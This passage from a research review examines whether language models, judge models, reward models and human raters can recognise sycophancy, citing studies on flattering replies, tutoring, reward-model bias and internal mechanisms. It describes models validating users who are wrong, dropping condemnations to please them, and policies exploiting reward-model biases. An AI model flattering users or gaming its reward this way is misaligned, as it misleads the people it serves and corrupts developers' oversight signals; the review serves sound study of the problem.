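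The FIGS judge flagged 48 of the 50 endorsing replies and none of the 50 supportive ones. ELEPHANT's validation scorer also flagged 48 endorsing replies, but it flagged all 50 supportive ones. This confirms the earlier worry that ELEPHANT can count appropriate empathy as sycophancy. ELEPHANT's framing scorer did better on these pairs, flagging 44 endorsing replies and 5 supportive ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues then had the same model answer the 50 prompts in six styles. Five styles were meant to reach the supported conclusion, and the sixth was meant to flatter. The table shows the share of replies that each scorer flagged.

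| Style | FIGS judge | ELEPHANT validation | ELEPHANT indirectness | ELEPHANT framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, sound conclusion | 6% | 94% | 10% | 70% |
| Cold, sound conclusion | 10% | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| Direct advice | 10% | 18% | 0% | 80% |
| Tentative suggestions | 0% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Working within the user's goal | 10% | 42% | 8% | 96% |
| Flattering endorsement | 82% | 100% | 16% | 96% |

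The FIGS judge caught 82% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged about 7% of sound ones (18 of 250). It flagged sound replies no more often when they were warm than when they were cold, so it did not rely on warmth. The framing scorer did well on the pairs, but once the style varied, it flagged most replies of every kind.

ELEPHANT's scorers may have read the replies correctly. They check whether a reply has a feature, such as acknowledgment of the user's feelings, but not whether that feature is appropriate. Training against such scores would therefore favor coldness even if the scorers made no mistakes. To show this, Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write 200 replies that offered no sympathy, didn't hedge, and challenged the user's premise wherever possible. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of them. The FIGS judge also passed most of them for sycophancy, but failed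 56.5% for lack of support. This audit doesn't apply to ELEPHANT's moral test.

These results are the most relevant to the title question, and they are encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. Much of the flattery was blatant, as in the example with the newborn. A reply as calm as "You did nothing wrong by cancelling" would be a harder test. The labels came from the instructions given to the writing model, so some replies labeled flattering may have been right to agree with the user, and some labeled sound may not have been. The people who built the judge also ran the test.

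### When the reply gives in politely

Sycophancy in tutoring is subtler, because a tutor is supposed to be gentle. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, wrote conversations in which a student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses for agreement. Some students appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right") and some to the tutor's sympathy ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). Others use advanced terms out of context, for example to defend a mistake about everyday motion with the language of relativity. The tutor can be warm, but it fails if its next reply endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction.

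GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors in six school subjects, producing 4,529 usable replies. Both models also judged every reply using the same rubric. Claude flagged 634 replies as sycophantic and GPT-5.2 flagged 120. They disagreed on 530 replies, most of which Claude flagged and GPT-5.2 passed. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 and labeled 520 as sycophantic.

The 98% figure covers only the replies the judges disagreed on, so it isn't their error rate across all replies. At least one judge was right about most of the disputed replies, and it was usually Claude. The two researchers who designed the test made the rulings, and other people might disagree with them about which replies are sycophantic.

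Both judges passed about 3,900 replies as not sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci checked a random sample of 98 of these and considered 10 sycophantic. At that rate, both judges would have missed about 400 sycophantic replies. Adding these to the known cases suggests that Claude caught roughly 60% of the sycophantic replies and GPT-5.2 caught 12%. Because the sample was small, Claude's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. False alarms seem to have been rare, since people overturned few of the disputed flags.

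GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own 2,263 replies as sycophantic, although 322 of them were ultimately labeled sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci think this mainly reflects a high threshold, because GPT-5.2 also missed 200 of 210 sycophantic replies by Claude that people had checked. But people mostly checked replies on which the judges disagreed, so that sample largely excludes sycophantic replies that both judges caught. Across all of Claude's replies, about 317 were ultimately labeled sycophantic and GPT-5.2 flagged 120, so it caught at most 38% of Claude's sycophantic replies, compared with none of its own.

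This gap could arise because GPT-5.2 is lenient toward its own style. But the two tutors also failed in different ways. Claude gave in most often to misplaced jargon (17.9% of those conversations), while GPT-5.2 gave in most often to appeals for sympathy (18.1%) and to authority (16.8%). GPT-5.2 may be better at noticing when a tutor endorses bad physics than when it softens a correction to spare someone's feelings. Either way, training GPT-5.2 as a tutor on its own judgments would not penalize sycophancy in these conversations.

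Graders can also make the opposite mistake, even when they are given the right answer. Pulipaka and colleagues reran part of SycEval, a benchmark in which a model answers mathematical and medical questions and a simulated user then disputes the answers. They had GPT-5.6-Luna answer 400 questions and respond to the most forceful objections, which included invented citations. GPT-4o graded 93 cases as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers and flagged 40 cases, only 29 of which GPT-4o had also flagged.

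Pulipaka and colleagues then read the 20 cases that Gemini's grades had marked as sycophantic but the FIGS judge had passed. In nine, the model had corrected a real mistake, which SycEval counts as sycophancy because the answer changed under pressure. In the other eleven, the model had kept its correct answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because the wording or format differed from the answer key. Seven of these replies began with a small concession, such as that the user was partly right, before rejecting the user's claim. Supportive replies often begin this way too, so a grader that considers only the concession would penalize them.

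### Why the studies disagree

Some of the apparent failures come from studies that measured something other than sycophancy. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured deference and found low agreement between people and a panel of three leading models. Even after each chatbot's ratings were averaged, which should remove much of the noise, the correlation was only 0.25 and could not be distinguished from zero. The correlation for guardedness, or caution about requests, was 0.63.

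In that study, however, deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. A reply that declined to say whether the sister was overreacting would count as deferential, while the validating reply, which takes a side, might not. The human ratings of deference also varied so much that even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.56 with them. The judges also agreed poorly with one another (0.32). The result shows that a vaguely defined trait is hard to rate, but it is poor evidence that models can't detect flattery.

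In the same study, the judges' ratings of how wordy a chatbot was correlated at 0.87 with its average word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to have considered whether the extra words were wanted, while the judges relied more on length. A judge that handled sycophancy similarly would look for praise and exclamation marks, so it would do well on replies written to be gushing and badly on calm ones.

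Counting changes of position creates a different problem, because it can penalize justified updates and miss sycophancy that involves no change of side. SYCON Bench, which tests whether models hold a position when users keep objecting, counts every change of side as a failure. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its method to 55 conversations in which the user produces valid new evidence. The method recorded a change of side in 25, but the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those, since the chatbot had been right to update. The judge also flagged nine conversations in which the chatbot had accommodated the user throughout without changing sides.

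These differences in definition also help explain which way the judges err. Judges that look for a feature, such as acknowledgment of feelings or a changed answer, mostly produce false alarms, while those that must decide whether warmth or agreement was warranted more often miss sycophancy. The FIGS judge missed 18% of the flattering replies and wrongly flagged 7% of the others, and nearly all of the tutoring judges' errors were misses.

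The FIGS judge might also overlook stubbornness. In 16 runs with eight chatbots and two sets of instructions, it never recorded a failure to update on good evidence, although about 55 scenarios in each run were designed to provoke one. The chatbots may have updated every time. But if the judge can't detect this failure, training with it could produce a model that resists users who are right.

### How far the premise holds

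The premise that models cannot recognize sycophancy is too strong as a general claim about models in 2026. Under light training, with the FIGS judge's hit rate of 82% and false alarm rate of 7%, a penalty of about 0.7 points per flag would cancel the 0.5-point advantage that sycophantic replies had in the earlier example. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated hit rate on the tutoring replies and almost no false alarms, the penalty would have to be about 0.8 points. With GPT-5.2 as the judge of the same replies, it would have to exceed 4 points.

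But these averages don't show the kind of error that matters most under stronger training. GPT-5.2 missed all the sycophancy in its own tutoring, so the premise holds completely in that case. Claude's misses may also be concentrated in the gentlest replies, although the audit was too small to tell. The best results for separating support from validation come from replies that a model was instructed to write, scored by a judge whose instructions had to be carefully tuned. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using that judge to train models, because a model could learn to satisfy the ten rules as the judge applies them without becoming less sycophantic.

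The evidence is thinnest for quarrels like the one with the sister. The most useful test would collect calm replies that chatbots wrote without being told to flatter, have a panel of people decide which ones side with the user without good reason, and report how often a judge model misses them. Until someone runs that test, high scores on obvious flattery are weak evidence that a judge model would catch a reply that leaves out the sister's lost shift.

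## Do models judge better than they behave?

A model can be a useful judge of its own replies if it recognizes flattery more reliably than it avoids writing it, even if it doesn't match human raters. Developers can then use its judgments to pick out its better replies and train it to write more like them. They can't rely on its judgments to improve its replies if it approves of whatever it would have written itself.

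Suppose 10 of every 100 replies a model writes are sycophantic, and it correctly judges 80% of the sycophantic replies and 80% of the sound ones. If a developer discards the replies the model flags as sycophantic, 2 sycophantic and 72 sound replies remain, so sycophancy falls from 10% to under 3%. The filtering helps even though the model errs twice as often when judging as when writing. But suppose the model wrote those 10 replies because it detected nothing wrong with them. It would then pass all 10 while still discarding 18 sound replies, and the sycophantic share would rise to 12%. To be useful, the judgments have to draw on something the model did not use when it wrote the replies.

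### Answers that models could write but not evaluate

In 2023, language models seemed to be better at producing answers than at judging them, compared with people. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks from 13 language datasets, asking them to write an answer in one version of each task and to choose among candidate answers in the other. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article, it was always correct if the alternatives were off topic, but correct only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

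That study compared models with people, so it doesn't show that the models judged worse than they wrote. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two abilities directly. Three models answered 905 quiz questions and then graded other models' answers without an answer key. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, covers only questions that the grader had answered correctly itself.

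| Model | Answered correctly | Graded correctly | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 20% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 84% |

The grading scores were low largely because the models struggled to grade answers from one weak model, Vicuna-13b. The last column is more worrying because GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 accepted most wrong answers even when they had just given the right one. Oh and colleagues suggest this may be a sycophantic bias in grading. A model can evidently have the relevant knowledge and not apply it when judging.

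Developers were meanwhile building methods on the opposite assumption, that checking a reply is easier than producing one, as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. In self-critique, a model drafts a reply, looks for faults in it and rewrites it. In self-improvement, a model rates its own replies and trains on the highest-rated ones.

### When checking is easier

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of judging. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models were much better at choosing among listed answers than at answering unaided. But deciding whether a single answer was right was almost as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at it. This is another reason to have a judge compare replies instead of scoring them one at a time, although comparing helps only if one of the replies is sound.

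Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three areas where models may judge answers better than they produce them: facts, problems with checkable solutions, and matters of taste. To study facts, they trained eight open models on invented ones, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, and they kept the ability to confirm it better when training moved on to other facts. Leading models showed the same gap on real facts. GPT-5.4 recalled the final score of only about half of the basketball games it was asked about from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

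The models also had a bias toward saying yes. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new one, models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old fact and the new one. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but it reduced the bias in Gemini 3. Smaller versions of a model lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. A developer who uses a small judge to save money may therefore get one that accepts the user's claims too easily.

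Quarrels like the one with the sister are closer to matters of taste, which these experiments did not cover. Sycophancy also differs from ignorance, because a model may be able to write a sound reply and still not write it for this user.

### The same argument from a user and from a stranger

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the setting matters. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second's full argument. The argument either came from a user objecting to the first model's answer, or appeared alongside that answer for the first model to judge which was more accurate. The table averages the results for eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. The last row is a calculation that assumes the first answer was right exactly half the time, which is roughly true of the cases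 they chose.

| | User objects | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer | 45% | 31% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the right one | 66% | 56% |
| Right in the end | 61% | 62% |

Models gave in to the user less often when judging side by side, but they also corrected their own mistakes less often, so they were only slightly more accurate. The benefit is larger if the user is usually wrong, because the models kept their right answers 69% of the time as judges, compared with 55% otherwise. GPT-4o mini, however, gave up right answers more often as a judge.

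Users' tone influenced the models more than users' reasons did. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", models adopted the suggested answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the full argument. They gave up 76% of their right answers. A judge that decides between two arguments is therefore not exposed to something that strongly influences the model's replies, at least on questions with known answers.

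### Judging a stranger and answering a user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on personal conduct. One example is a post narrated by a juror who recognizes the defendant as someone who behaved badly in college, tells nobody, and influences the jury. The defendant gets 18 years. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the same post came from the user, the model only noted that jurors should be impartial. When also told that the user had been feeling sad, it called a sense of satisfaction understandable.

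The comparison used 200 posts from the Reddit forum in ELEPHANT's moral test. For each post, seven models each gave five detached evaluations, from which the majority verdict was taken, and one reply to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies left out 27.7% of the condemnations it made as a detached evaluator, the lowest share, and Llama 3.3's left out 46.3%, the highest. The reverse, condemning in the reply but not in the evaluation, was rare, at 4.0% for Llama and zero for Claude.

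Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The detached prompt asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, whereas the other prompt contained only the post, so a model could have left out its verdict because it wasn't explicitly asked for one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) made a tighter comparison on factual questions, changing only whether the mistaken belief belonged to the user ("I") or to someone else ("they"). The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to the summary in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

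The detached verdicts aren't necessarily right either. Qwen condemned 58% of the narrators, while Claude condemned 94% of the same people. A detached judge is less lenient toward users but may be too harsh. Training on Claude's verdicts would produce a much sterner model than training on Qwen's.

Telling the models about the user's mood made them withhold condemnation more often. Loneliness had the largest average effect (12.9 percentage points) and joy the smallest (7.8). In a second test on unpopular opinions, negative moods mostly made the models avoid taking a position. When GPT-4o disagreed with an opinion in its detached evaluation, describing the user as angry made it 63 percentage points more likely to take no position in its reply. A judge that checks only for agreement would miss these evasions.

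### What happens inside the model

These experiments suggest that models sometimes hold back what they would otherwise say. Researchers have looked for signs of this in models' internal activity. Pandey, whose DPO training on quiz questions reduced sycophancy, examined attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, in twelve open models. The heads that best distinguished true statements from false ones were mostly the same heads that distinguished users' correct beliefs from mistaken ones (median overlap 67%).

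When Pandey switched off the shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B, its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model apparently needed these heads to resist a user but could judge statements without them. Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. In Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, an update to the later stages of training cut such agreement from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained the same.

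A simpler test supports this for factual claims. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes conversations in which users relied on a false assumption. When asked separately to choose between the assumption and its correction, two models chose the correction over 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for conversations in which they had given in immediately. Choosing between two statements is easier than noticing an error unprompted, but it is similar to what a pairwise judge does.

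In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) complicate the idea that models find the right answer and then suppress it. They used science questions that three open models answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They then copied internal activity from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to find where the correct answer came back. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model selected its answer only from layer 17 onward, and by then the attention heads that select answers were carrying the wrong one.

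In these cases, the user's opinion seems to redirect the model's search before it finds the right answer. Disabling a small set of heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged. But when users only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with Pandey's, since a model might register that Sydney is not the capital without retrieving Canberra. They also suggest having a judge work out the right answer before it reads the user's opinion, which may otherwise redirect the judge too.

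It is less clear whether any of this applies to advice. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect when the models gave in to users on facts, then tested the classifiers on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.91 for Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B. Evidence about factual sycophancy may therefore apply to opinions in some models but not others.

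### Knowing and not saying, or not knowing

A judge with the same knowledge and standards as the model can correct a sycophantic reply only if the model would have given a better answer without the pressure of the conversation. Otherwise, the judge will make the same mistake.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate sycophancy from uncertainty. They had seven models answer multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a new, wrong answer and recorded how often the model switched. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when they had been certain and 37.6% when they had not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%.

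Models are therefore much easier to sway when they are uncertain, but they are certain about many questions, so those questions can still account for most of the switching. Calculated from the published rates, about 70% of GPT-5.4's switches on economics questions and about 40% on business questions came when it had been certain. A detached judge would have the best chance of correcting these switches. The percentages are upper estimates of the share it could correct, because a model that always gives the same answer may always be wrong, and Guo and colleagues did not separate right first answers from wrong ones.

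The model that validated the concert-goer can probably recognize that they were at fault, even though its reply left that out. The message mentions the promise, the concert and the lost shift, and many models would fault a stranger who did the same. A developer can check by asking the model about the same behavior from "Person A". If it faults Person A, it has the knowledge to judge its own reply. Neither the supportive reply nor the cold reply's verdict needs correction.

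Now suppose the user never mentions the missed shift and says only that the sister is making a fuss about one Saturday. Neither the model nor the judge can know how the cancellation affected her. The judge can still object to "You did nothing wrong", because a one-sided account doesn't justify that much confidence.

The problem is harder when the model's standards are wrong. Suppose the user cancelled because they wanted a quiet evening, and the model believes that anyone may break a promise to get some rest. It would excuse Person A as readily as the user, and a judge with the same standard would approve of its reply. Li, Menon and colleagues would not count this reply as sycophantic, because they measure sycophancy as the gap between the model's detached verdict and its reply. But measured against what the user's conduct merits, the reply is sycophantic, and only a judge with different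 standards would catch it.

### Does the judge take the user's side?

Judges are often less detached than in these experiments. To grade a reply, a judge usually reads the user's message, including the appeal that may have swayed the model. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own sycophantic tutoring.

Other kinds of context also influence judges. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the agent because of a false note attributed to an expert. It gave a score of 0.70, while a judge that had not seen the note gave 0.99. Like a sycophantic model, the first judge gave the wrong answer despite having found the right one, though the pressure came from a supposed expert rather than an upset user.

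Some influences mainly make judges more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), judges graded answers about videos after reading a few graded examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judges accepted 20–30 percentage points more answers than people did. When most were rejections, the judges accepted about as many answers as people did. A conversation full of agreement might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

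*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested sycophancy as one of twelve biases that can distort a judge's verdict. On its bias scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.7 for sycophancy, while four newer models scored between 8.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 14.8 (o4-mini). Newer judges seem harder to sway, but they still show some bias.

Instructions can make a judge more skeptical. The FIGS judge reads the whole conversation, but Pulipaka and colleagues tell it to identify which conclusion the user favors before it can pass a reply. It must also treat a reply as sycophantic if the reply calls the user's plan justified based only on the user's account. The judge agrees well with people, which suggests that a judge can read the user's side and still judge well, but doesn't show how much these instructions helped.

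None of these studies of judges ran the more direct test, which would keep the facts and the reply's verdict the same and change only whether the judge reads the story as the user's own or as a stranger's. Developers can reduce the risk by splitting the task into two calls to the model. In the first, the model gives a verdict on a third-person version of the story without reading the reply, which keeps the user's plea away from the judge. In the second, it identifies only which side the reply takes. This step seems feasible, since GPT-4.1 did a similar task for Li, Menon and colleagues and agreed well with the majority of three human annotators (a kappa above 0.75).

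## Do reward models and human raters favor the sycophantic reply?

A developer who doesn't trust a prompted judge can take grades from a trained reward model or directly from people, but neither is a safe substitute. Reward models often favor replies that agree with users who are wrong. Ordinary raters tend to like agreement and not to notice it when the tone is calm. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward model can inherit a bias in people's choices.

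### The reward model behind Claude 2

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied both human raters and reward models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. For the human raters, they used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 labeled how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict the crowd-workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowd-workers also favored truthful replies.

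Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, since a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model preferred them to the short corrections 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained corrections to the agreeing replies, but on the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself found most plausible, it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for full, well-written answers. That preference explains the 45% less well, because those corrections also included explanations.

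Best-of-N selection had mixed effects. Using this reward model to select from up to 32 replies per prompt by an ordinary model made the chosen replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to give biased feedback on their arguments.

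In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the most plausible misconceptions, the reply that the reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that picks a truthful reply whenever there is one. So at least one reply was truthful for roughly three quarters of these misconceptions, and in about two thirds of those cases the reward model scored a sycophantic reply highest.

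The same reward model selected less sycophantic replies when Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Its ordinary scores therefore did not reflect everything it could detect.

### Reward models since then

Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest without a suggestion from the user, then added one. A perfect reward model would favor the suggested answer 100% of the time when it was right and 0% of the time when it was wrong.

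| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

The two Llama reward models have the same size and base model, but one favored replies that agreed with mistaken users almost twice as often as the other, so how a developer trains a reward model seems to matter a great deal. Shapira and colleagues used a slightly different measure, and their figure of 30–40% of prompts falls in the same range.

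Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from the reward models' internal activity. This worked fairly well for biases about length and hedging, but for sycophancy it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Papadatos and Freedman's probe reduced flattery, but they tested it on feedback about poems, where the user's opinion is never the correct answer.

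Other biases may favor sycophancy indirectly. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The validating reply to the concert-goer could therefore gain points for sounding certain, since it says "You did nothing wrong" while the supportive one says "I don't think she's overreacting". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward long replies also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. The paper also cites evidence that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, so rewarding warmth could have the same effect.

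### Obvious flattery

Prompted judges can be worse than reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a model answer each one and then rewrite the answer to be more sycophantic. The added sycophancy was obvious. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the rewritten answer praises the user's "insightful question".

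People preferred the flattering version about 50% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred it roughly 75–85% of the time. Four reward models preferred it about as often as people did, or a little less. These judges are now old, and they were asked to choose the better reply without a rubric for sycophancy like the one in FIGS. But a developer who asks a model only which reply is better may get judgments that favor flattery more often than people's do.

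The reward models matched people on average but often disagreed with them on individual pairs. They differed from the majority of human raters on 40.6% of the pairs, while two graders choosing at random would differ on 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the flattering reply always lost. Disagreement rose to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favored flattery less than people did. That increase may not be a failure if the developer's goal is to reduce flattery rather than to copy people's tolerance for it.

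Giving a model written principles doesn't reliably remove the bias either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into separate criteria for scoring replies. They had three open models rank replies using the constitution, and estimated how much weight each criterion carried in those rankings. To score sycophancy, they checked whether a reply's substance changed when they removed the user's opinion from the prompt.

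The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. Because the reward was a weighted sum, Gaebler and colleagues could see this weight and change it to a penalty. Models they trained on the corrected reward were less sensitive to users' opinions. An ordinary reward model outputs only a total, so the same bias would be much harder to find.

### What people choose

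Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, using three large sets of human choices. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, Chatbot Arena contains votes by the site's users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model labeled the users' claims and how much each reply agreed with them. The table shows how often people chose the reply that agreed more minus how often they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

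| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many comparisons in which the two replies were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 0.5-point advantage for sycophantic replies in the earlier examples corresponds to a choice rate of about 62%, somewhat higher than these averages. The averages also include many cases in which agreeing was right.

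The bottom two rows are the most relevant to the quarrel with the sister. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is where it does the most harm. Voters there usually grade replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that such raters would be more biased than independent ones. The contrast with Community Alignment is consistent with that conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, replies and instructions to raters. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement.

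### The experiments in *Science*

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people on how sycophantic replies affect those who read them. Choices in a dataset don't show this effect. Largely the same group built ELEPHANT.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which most users had blamed the poster. Half read a reply from GPT-4o that said the poster was not at fault, and the others read a reply in a similar style that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7.

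| Rating | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I should repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic source more, both its competence and its morals. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice. A warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants rated the advice higher when they believed it came from a person, but this belief did not change how sycophancy affected their judgment.

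Training on ratings like these would favor the sycophantic reply. But the experiments exaggerate how much people prefer sycophancy to good advice. In the experiments where participants discussed real conflicts, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title). Some participants had presumably behaved well and got blamed anyway, so they had good reason to trust that chatbot less. None of the experiments included a third option like the supportive reply to the concert-goer. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

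The imagined conflicts are a fairer comparison because the crowd had blamed the poster in those cases. But each participant saw only one reply. Raters who produce preference pairs see two side by side, so they may more easily notice what one leaves out.

### Not noticing, and noticing but liking it

To mark down a sycophantic reply, a rater has to see that it takes the user's side, see that the facts don't justify this, and care enough to give it a lower grade. People can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

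Cheng and colleagues' participants almost certainly noticed that a reply telling them they were not in the wrong took their side. Yet they often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, and in the earlier version of the paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often for the sycophantic chatbots as for the others. Many participants therefore seem to have believed that they deserved the agreement, but the experiments can't separate this belief from simple enjoyment of the agreement. One way to separate them would be to tell participants that the chatbot sides with everyone and then ask for their ratings again.

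In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), participants more clearly failed to notice the sycophancy. The study asked 24 beginners to fix faulty machine learning programs using two chatbots. One confirmed the user's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but they behaved similarly when the user was right. Participants did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and more often relied on its unhelpful advice. Still, 71% said they had noticed no difference, and on average they rated both chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. A study of 24 people could miss a modest difference in ratings, but these participants clearly had no strong dislike of the chatbot that misled them.

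When people recognize flattery, they don't seem to reward it much. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were indifferent to gushing replies on average, and in Yu and Rau's experiment, trust fell once replies became openly sycophantic. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, because the replies in their imagined conflicts argued calmly that the poster had done nothing wrong. People may dislike praise that sounds excessive but still like a verdict in their favor that sounds reasoned.

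A rater other than the user has little to gain from hearing that the user did nothing wrong, but that independence doesn't help the rater see what is wrong with a reply. In Sharma and colleagues' study, five crowd-workers who did not hold the misconceptions they were judging compared each pair of replies. They usually preferred a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why over one that agreed with it, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became more plausible. They had no internet access, so being able to check facts might have helped, though in a family quarrel there is often nothing to look up.

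### Do experts do better?

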